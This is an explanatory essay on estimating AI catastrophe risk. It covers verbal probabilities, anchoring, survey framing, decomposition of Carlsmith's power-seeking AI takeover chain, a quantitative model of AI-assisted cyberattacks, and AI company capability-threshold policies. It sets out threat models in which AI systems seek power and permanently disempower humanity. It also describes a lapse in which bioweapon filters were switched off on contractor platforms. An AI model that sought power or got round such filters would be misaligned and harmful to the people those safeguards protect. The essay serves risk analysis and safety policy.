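Readers tended to interpret every term as closer to 50% than the panel meant. Carelessness would explain some of this, because careless guesses about a term that means "over 90%" are much more likely to be too low than too high. Some readers may also have reported what they believed about the climate instead of what they thought the panel meant. Among Americans, interpretations varied with political ideology.

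Putting the range next to the word worked much better than putting it in a separate table. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of readers who understood them as the panel intended. Budescu (2016) recommended that the panel also let its authors narrow a range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)". A column headed "likely" in a risk matrix also needs a range, so that readers understand the word as intended.

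Experts in the same field don't necessarily agree on what a probability word means either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because a 10% chance of an avalanche is alarmingly high, so a strong word seems right. A researcher who calls an AI takeover "likely" may similarly mean "likely enough to worry about".

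Words meant to reassure can also alarm people. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of health research, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. If people read AI documents the same way, a developer that called catastrophic failures "rare" would frighten them far more than it intended.

Vague words can also make opponents seem to agree. The climate panel defines "unlikely" as anything from 0 to 33%. In the adversarial collaboration, the typical sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and the typical concerned participant put it at 25%, so both could have called it unlikely. The percentages show the disagreement, but they may make each side seem to know more than it does. Writing "unlikely (0.1%, mostly a guess)" would avoid both problems.

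### The wheel and its replications

A number that people have just seen can influence their estimates even when it carries no information, an effect known as anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had participants watch a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

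Anchoring has held up better than many other findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with over 6,000 people in 36 groups and found larger effects than the original studies did. The project did not repeat the wheel experiment. In one question, people read either that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco or that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Both statements are true, and people might reasonably treat them as hints. The project therefore shows that numbers in a question strongly affect the answers, but it provides less evidence about numbers that everyone knows to be random.

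Anchoring is weaker when people know the subject well or have to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Warning them about it does little. Questions about human extinction seem especially vulnerable, because few people have a settled answer and nothing limits how far off they can be. titotal contrasts this with guessing the population of Tanzania. Most people don't know it, but they know it is less than 20 billion and more than 10,000. Common sense doesn't rule out either 10% or one in a billion as the probability of extinction.

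### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording can change AI researchers' estimates of risk. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked one set of researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another set almost the same question, but specified people's inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and the median was 10%. The second median should be lower than the first, since losing control is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes.

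Psychologists have often found that people judge an event more likely when the question describes how it could happen, which may explain the difference here. But the medians exaggerate that difference, since the averages were 16% and 19%. Most people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. A third version, which asked about advances in AI within the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%, although a deadline should lower the answer if it changes it at all.

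The format of the question may matter too. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could come to have experiences, some respondents gave the probability of an event by a fixed year and others gave the year by which it would reach a fixed probability. AI Impacts used the same two formats to ask about human-level AI, and respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years expected human-level AI later.

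The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed the American public. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from that group examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples |
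|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. At least one of the two medians must be wildly wrong.

titotal thinks anchoring is the best explanation. The lightning example may have pulled estimates down, or the percentage format may have pulled them up, because the percentages people meet in daily life are mostly between 1 and 100. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that the institute changed two things at once. One reader proposed separating them. Some people would see rare events as percentages, and others would see common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

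Unlike a wheel of fortune, the lightning example teaches people something about the scale. The median respondent put extinction from AI at a hundredth of the chance of death by lightning. Someone who had never thought about how small one in 300,000 is might learn from the example and give a better answer. Or they might assume that the researchers wanted a tiny number. We can't tell from the survey which effect the example had.

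Odds can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake would have typed a larger X to express more worry. For risks below 1%, counting cases out of the same total is clearer. The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI would then be 38 in 10,000 for superforecasters and 300 in 10,000 for AI experts.

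The format probably sways experts less than the public. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because the experts mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect much smaller than the public's drop of six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the format moved experts by only a factor of 100, their median of 3% would become 0.03%.

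### Whether published P(doom) figures anchor one another

titotal suggests that estimates can spread through a community. A prominent thinker makes up a figure of 5% for some new danger, others adjust their own figures towards it, and soon 5% is the moderate position. Had the first person said 0.1%, that might have become the norm.

This is plausible but is a conjecture. When several public figures say 10% or 20%, they may have anchored on one another, but they may also have read the same arguments or deliberately given weight to colleagues' opinions, as Hinton may have done in giving his lower figure. A preference for round numbers also produces clusters. In the geopolitical tournaments, about three quarters of forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

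Some evidence also counts against a strong anchoring effect, at least among people with settled views. Participants in the existential risk tournament spent months discussing one another's forecasts, and the two groups stayed far apart. If seeing a number were enough to bring people into agreement, their forecasts should have converged. Journalists, politicians and others new to the subject are probably easier to sway. An experiment could show some newcomers a published estimate of 1% and others one of 50%, then ask for their own. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the wording and format of a question can change the answer.

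### From 20% to one in a million

The rounding study supports using numbers for many questions about AI, such as whether a law will pass this year or whether a model will reach a certain score by March. These resemble the tournament questions, which people forecast an average of 76 days before they closed. The study provides much less support for using numbers to forecast extinction by 2100.

Most forecasters could not make fine distinctions near zero, even for events only months away. When Friedman and colleagues replaced every forecast between 0 and 14% with the middle of that band, the median Brier score for forecasters in general improved by 0.5%. So the difference between a typical person's 2% and 10% carried little reliable information. The same change made superforecasters' scores 32% worse, which shows that their low forecasts contained useful detail. Friedman told the US Holocaust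 Memorial Museum, which studies the risk of mass killings, that precision brought especially large gains for very rare events.

"Rare" means something different for extinction from AI, however. Both median forecasts from the tournament would fall into the lowest of the seven bands. Rounding to whole percentages, the finest scale in the study, would turn both 0.1% and 0.01% into zero, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell those two probabilities apart.

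Such differences barely change the Brier score, but they matter to a government that calculates expected losses. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 1% chance means an expected loss of $10 billion and a 0.1% chance means $1 billion. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that ratios matter for this kind of calculation, while differences in percentage points matter more to someone who wants to bring a risk below a limit such as 5%. An estimate accurate to within a few percentage points is good enough for many decisions when the probability is between 20% and 80%, but when the probability is close to zero, an error of that size can make the expected loss wrong by a factor of ten or more.

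People also usually ignore very unlikely events but overestimate their probability when asked about them, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023). The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, using simulated worlds in which researchers know the true probabilities. It also planned to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Such comparisons may be easier than giving a number, though the public survey suggests that people's answers will depend on which familiar risk is used.

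Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell two very small probabilities apart, society should treat the smaller one as if it were the larger. A commenter on the institute's plans objected that forecasters probably overestimate such probabilities more often than they underestimate them. People rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%, so they are more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, the precautionary rule would exaggerate the risk further.

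A tiny estimate can also be too low because the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose an analyst calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the analyst's argument is flawed, and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if it is, then the chance of a flawed argument and a catastrophe together is one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the analyst's figure, so checking the argument would improve the estimate far more than refining the original calculation. Adding decimals to the new figure wouldn't make it more accurate either, because the 1% and the 0.1% are both guesses,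 and multiplying them doesn't make them more precise.

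## Building an estimate by multiplying steps

Forecasters often estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by splitting the path to disaster into steps, judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. Risk analysts call this decomposition.

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. The last column gives the running product of the probabilities.

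| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
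| Some AI systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small changes to the probabilities compound when they are multiplied. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%.

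In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% without saying which premises had changed. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain would get about 10% from his other four numbers, but should probably revise those four too. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about the third premise was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and AI that arrives early leaves less time.

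### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each multiply to about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses the forecast to argue that long lists of stages tend to make events look too unlikely.

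One reason is that people forget to update as they move down the list. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation. To judge whether Trump could collect enough delegates in the spring, Silver had to assume that Trump had already done well in the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured Trump as the weak candidate he had seemed to Silver that August.

People also hesitate to give high probabilities. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A forecaster who has read about overconfidence may be uncomfortable with 90%. But if an event needs ten steps that each have a 99% chance, its probability is about 90%. A forecaster who never goes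 above 90% for a step will put it at 35% at most.

The third problem is that a disaster may not need every step on the list. Someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, for example, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith accepts this, so he treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises.

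Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks this adjustment is far too small. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that catastrophe requires all six conditions in Carlsmith's model, while any one of several conditions can cause it in Soares's. If humanity has to get six things right and has an 80% chance with each, it gets all six right only 26% of the time.

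Lists of ways to fail can also mislead. Five independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a total risk of 41%. If all five depend on the failure of the same safeguard, the total could be as low as 10%.

Multiplication is still valid, because the probability that two things both happen always equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Carlsmith points out that people who estimate a catastrophe directly, or in very few steps, can overlook how many conditions it requires. He tried a version with three premises and got about the same answer (65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%). As he admits, this is a weak check because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones.

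The best argument for a chain is that it shows where people disagree. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions were based on Carlsmith's premises, but they assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence and set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. For the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the result is 29.6%. Most of the difference comes from one step, whether an AI that has begun to do serious damage would go on to disempower humanity. The self-described experts gave this 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. The two sides could therefore argue more productively about how to contain AI than about the incentives to build it.

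The survey also asked for the overall probability directly, and the average answer was 23.2%, somewhat higher than the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction, but it is small. Some of it may instead arise because people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others.

### When steps share a cause

Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, and everything depends on whether AI turns out to be hard to control. If it is hard to control, each step has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely would give each step 50% if asked about it alone. Multiplying these averages gives

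0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

The true probability is the average over the two cases:

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

The first answer is too low by a factor of almost ten. The forecaster can fix this by updating after each step, since every step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control.

| Step | Probability, given that the earlier steps happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 90% |
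| 5 | 90% |

These numbers multiply to 0.30. Decomposition therefore works even when the steps share uncertainty, as long as the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Estimating those conditional probabilities is hard in practice, because few people would guess that one success should move them from 50% to 82%.

### Which average to report

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* starts from the same survey answers, but its headline estimate is only 1.6%. Its method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we have found no aliens. It draws a random value for each step from the spread of answers and multiplies these values, rather than multiplying the average answers. It repeats this many times, as the cyber study did with its experts' ranges. Each product represents a world that might be ours. A single low value is enough to make the product low,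 so low-risk worlds are common. The risk is below 3% in more than half of all the simulated worlds.

The essay combines these worlds into one number by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Very small values pull this average down sharply. In the five-step example, the risk is either 59% or 0.001%. The ordinary average is 30%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 0.4%.

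Critics rejected this choice because a person who doesn't know which world they live in faces the ordinary average of the possible risks. If 1,000 planets build AI, half with a 59% risk and half with a 0.001% risk, about 295 will suffer a catastrophe. An insurer who charged each planet for a 0.4% risk would expect to pay for only four catastrophes and go bankrupt.

The geometric mean is a proper way to combine experts' opinions on a yes-or-no question, where it is the same as the logarithmic pooling that Lohn describes. But the essay presents its simulated results as possible worlds, and the critics are right in that case. If the computer draws the steps independently, the ordinary average of the results is close to 18.7%, the product of the average answers. Most of the fall to 1.6% would then come from the choice of average rather than from new information about AI.

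The method also handles extreme answers awkwardly. Answers of 0% and 100% can't be converted into usable odds, so the author changed them to 1% and 99%. A respondent who wrote 99.9% therefore counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

Still, the spread of results is useful because, like Lohn's triplets, it shows how far new evidence could move the estimate. The essay recommends more research on whether humanity could stop an AI that already had substantial resources. The author doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible, and says that a 1.6% chance of dying would be a reason to think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger.

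### Where 17.42% comes from

In 2026 a writer on an effective altruism forum published a P(doom) of 17.42%, up from 3.38% a year earlier. The writer began with eleven claims that would each rule out doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "AI won't be a physical threat". Multiplying the chances that each claim is false gave 42.22%. A long chain doesn't have to produce a small number, since eleven steps at about 92% each multiply to 42%.

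The writer then took account of superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. The final figure gives them a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The writer admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 70% would have given 13.3% and a weight of 50% would have given 21.6%, so even the first digit is uncertain. The writer also considered a logarithmic adjustment, which would have given about 4.9% with the same 60% weight. The two decimals come from the arithmetic and are far finer than the differences that even superforecasters could distinguish in the rounding study.

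Most of the rise from 3.38% came from a change of method. The previous year, the writer had cut a product of 37.5% by more than a factor of ten to account for past failed predictions of doom, the superforecasters' views and the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. The writer later decided this adjustment was a mistake. With the new method and the same superforecaster median, the old 37.5% would have become 15.5%, so about 12 of the 14 percentage points came from the new formula and only about 2 from changed views on the eleven claims. A reader who saw only the two headline figures might think the writer had found alarming new evidence.

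### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Decomposition can draw on more evidence when some of the steps already happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for estimating how much AI adds to a risk. The cyber study by Murray and colleagues applies this method to nine kinds of attack.

1. **Choose scenarios.** Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities. The researchers looked for combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI, and kept nine.
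2. **Split each scenario into parts.** The researchers start from the same four factors as in the phishing example, from the number of attackers to the damage per success. They then split the chance of success into stages such as breaking in and spreading through the network.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The researchers used incident records and had an expert review each model. As a test, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false, and he objected to all three.
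4. **Choose evidence about AI.** They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, whose tasks they could rank by difficulty.
5. **Ask experts what the evidence implies.** A typical question is how likely a criminal gang would be to complete a stage if it had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. **Combine the answers.** Repeated random draws from the experts' ranges give a distribution of yearly losses.

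The method partly addresses each problem in the multiple-stage fallacy. Experts estimate the probability of each stage assuming the attacker has completed the one before. If an attacker has two routes, the model can include both. For example, if trickery works 20% of the time, exploiting a software flaw works 30% of the time, and the two succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). Each simulation uses one expert's answers for every stage, which preserves any consistent pessimism in that expert's estimates.

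The fifth step takes the most work. For the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts.

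The results suggest that the AI available in October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The increases came from different parts of the model in different scenarios. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

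In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But some of the reduction seems to be an accident of the method. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates the mean from the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value:

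mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the damage without AI is between $1 million and $21 million, with a best guess of $2 million, the mean is $5 million. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges. If they changed only the highest value, to $3 million, the mean would fall to $2 million. The model would then show AI cutting the damage by 60%, although nobody had said it would.

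Multiplication also turns moderate disagreements into large ones. On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% lower, the expected loss is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference.

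### What the modellers still can't do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Murray, Lohn and Wisakanto are among its authors, so much of the criticism comes from people who build such models.

One objection is that most models treat their parts as independent without good reason. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The number of attackers also depends on how often attacks succeed. If AI doubles the success rate and this attracts 50% more attackers, losses triple, but a model that holds the number of attackers fixed would show losses only doubling. Modelling every such link is hard because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45.

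The models also describe one attack against a fixed defence, whereas real defenders respond during the attack and change their methods from month to month. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders catch up, the estimates will be too high.

Incomplete coverage, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Nine scenarios leave out most of the ways AI could help criminals, and within each scenario the model assigns zero probability to routes that nobody thought of. Jackson and colleagues say that many such models may in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is serious, but not that it is below an acceptable limit.

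Adding detail does not reliably improve an estimate. Smaller steps are easier to match to a particular test of AI ability, but each one needs its own estimate. The workshop participants thought a more detailed model could give a false sense of accuracy where data are poor. An expert who judges directly whether a spy agency could break into a network may allow for methods that a detailed list would miss.

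Above all, nobody can yet check the models against the catastrophes they are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of yearly losses, but one safeguard helps more than another in both, a company can have some confidence in that ranking. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models use estimates from the same language model, because they may share its mistakes.

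Some predictions about cybercrime are easier to test. One of the models predicts that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, each ransomware gang will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. If it doesn't appear, the estimates behind that model need revising. If it does, the firms will still have to work out how much of it AI caused, since criminals also change their methods for other reasons.

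## Capability tiers in AI company safety frameworks

AI developers rarely know enough about attackers to model yearly losses, so most large ones base their safety policies on the narrower question of what a model can do. They describe a dangerous ability, test for it, and commit to certain safeguards once a model has it. This description is called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

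### From a description to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff identify a way that AI could cause such harm, then describe the ability a model would need. In biology, a model reaches the lower of two thresholds if its help would let a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

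OpenAI can't directly test whether a model would help novices build a weapon, because it would have to ask them to build one. Instead, it uses substitute tests, such as questions about fixing problems in the laboratory processes involved. If the model reaches a score chosen in advance, it may have reached the threshold, and staff can order slower studies, including laboratory trials and attempts by experts to extract dangerous help. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. Users may still find better ways to use the model later, so OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do.

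A group of senior OpenAI staff weighs the score alongside all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. If the leaders decide that the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before release.

Models can improve between tests, so companies also need a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer. The company dropped that number in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise one. Since then it has relied more on requiring staff to show that a model is well below a threshold. If they can't make a good case, they apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it means outsiders can't infer from the stricter safeguards that a model is dangerous.

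### The levels at three companies

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, uses these levels only for protections the company already maintains, mainly ASL-3, and describes dangerous abilities separately. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. The two companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons look similar but trigger different responses.

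| Threshold | Ability | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain ASL-3 protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, new types of weapon | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons require | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers |
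| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Add security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, the level for weapons of mass destruction covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition comes closer to describing risk than the other two companies' definitions, but DeepMind still has to judge how much harm to expect.

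Measuring "help" also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company might compare each model only with the one before, and a long series of small improvements could then make weapons much easier to build without any single model reaching the threshold.

The companies also watch for different dangers. OpenAI has thresholds for hacking, while Anthropic has none. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this odd. He understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice.

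These levels form an ordinal scale within each category, but the same label means different things in different categories. A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse, whereas High in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. OpenAI sensibly removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions.

### Same level, different risk

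Suppose three models are equally good at helping people carry out cyberattacks, so all three are in the same capability tier. The first is open to the public with strong filters. Anyone can download the second, which has no filters. Only a small group of testers can use the third. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 attempts a serious attack, and that a model's help raises an attacker's chance of causing $20 million of damage by one percentage point. Each attacker who gets help then adds $200,000 to the expected loss.

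| | Public, with filters | Downloadable, no filters | Testers only, no filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 5 million | 1,000 |
| Expected attackers | 500 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Share who get past the filters | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Attackers who get help | 10 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Added expected loss | $2 million | $10 million | $2,000 |

The downloadable model adds 5,000 times as much risk as the one for testers. If someone published a trick that got half of all attackers past the first model's filters, the expected loss from that model would rise from $2 million to $50 million, but its level would stay the same.

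From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with bioweapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the logs.

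Anthropic later had an AI model search the conversations for harmful biology. Most of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because it had learned of a gap in their safeguards, not because the models had become more capable.

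### How Anthropic's policy changed

In its early policies, Anthropic set thresholds and promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models.

Anthropic began moving away from a single ladder of levels well before version 3. At first, "ASL" referred both to a class of models and to the safeguards they needed. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards. It also decided that a model reaching the original threshold for surviving and copying itself should prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter protections. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below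 because, it said, thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be far ahead in biology and behind in autonomy, so a single number for the whole model doesn't show which safeguards it needs.

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) says the levels worked well inside the company. Staff needed ASL-3 safeguards to launch more capable models, so they treated the safeguards as a requirement and built increasingly accurate filters for chemical and biological weapons content. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built some of the filters anyway, but a launch requirement is a plausible way to get engineers' attention.

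The levels were less useful for persuading governments and competitors. Anthropic had hoped to show them evidence of danger when a model clearly crossed a threshold, but its models approached thresholds without definitely passing them. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models when it was unsure, but its uncertainty was a weak reason to require other companies to do the same.

Higher levels might also have required measures that no company could take alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard that would stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and calls it "currently not possible". Williams and Freund mention another problem, which is that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so could force it to pause.

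Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved security against theft by states to the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also removed language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It kept narrower commitments to delay, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

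In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk together, and cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. They can therefore account for a broken filter, which doesn't change a model's capability level.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but later changed their minds. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have caused more outcry than admitting to high risk in a report. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They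 therefore prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

Their most lasting criticism is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The current policy requires outside review in only two cases: when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it. The August 2026 Risk Report gives some support to both sides. Anthropic used it to disclose the contractor problem and correct its earlier rating, which is what the reports are for. But Anthropic had missed the problem in its February report, which did not consider the contractor platforms.

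### Biology's "zone of ambiguity"

By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results didn't show that the risk was high either, because a person with a correct protocol may still fail to carry it out in the lab.

Laboratory trials measure this more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

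This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent biologists, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Suppose 10% of people would finish the tasks unaided and 20% would finish them with AI. A trial with about 76 people in each group would detect that difference less than half the time, even though a doubling would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

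Trials are also slow. Anthropic complains that more powerful models are available by the time results arrive, and this trial's results came out in February 2026 but covered models from mid-2025. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as reaching the company's threshold for known types of weapon. This is consistent with the trial, because the model was newer and Anthropic applies safeguards when it can't rule a danger out.

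For new types of weapon, the judgment depends heavily on wording. Until May 2026, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Anthropic then changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, to more closely match the threat it was worried about. Its models might have met the old threshold, since the August Risk Report says they may give such attackers significant help, but the report concludes that they do not meet the new one.

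Mowshowitz objects that the new wording ignores every route except replacing experts. A model that made a weapons programme's existing specialists twice as fast would still bring the weapon closer without replacing any of them. But the old wording, "significantly help", is so vague that two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. The new wording is more definite but leaves out some of the danger.

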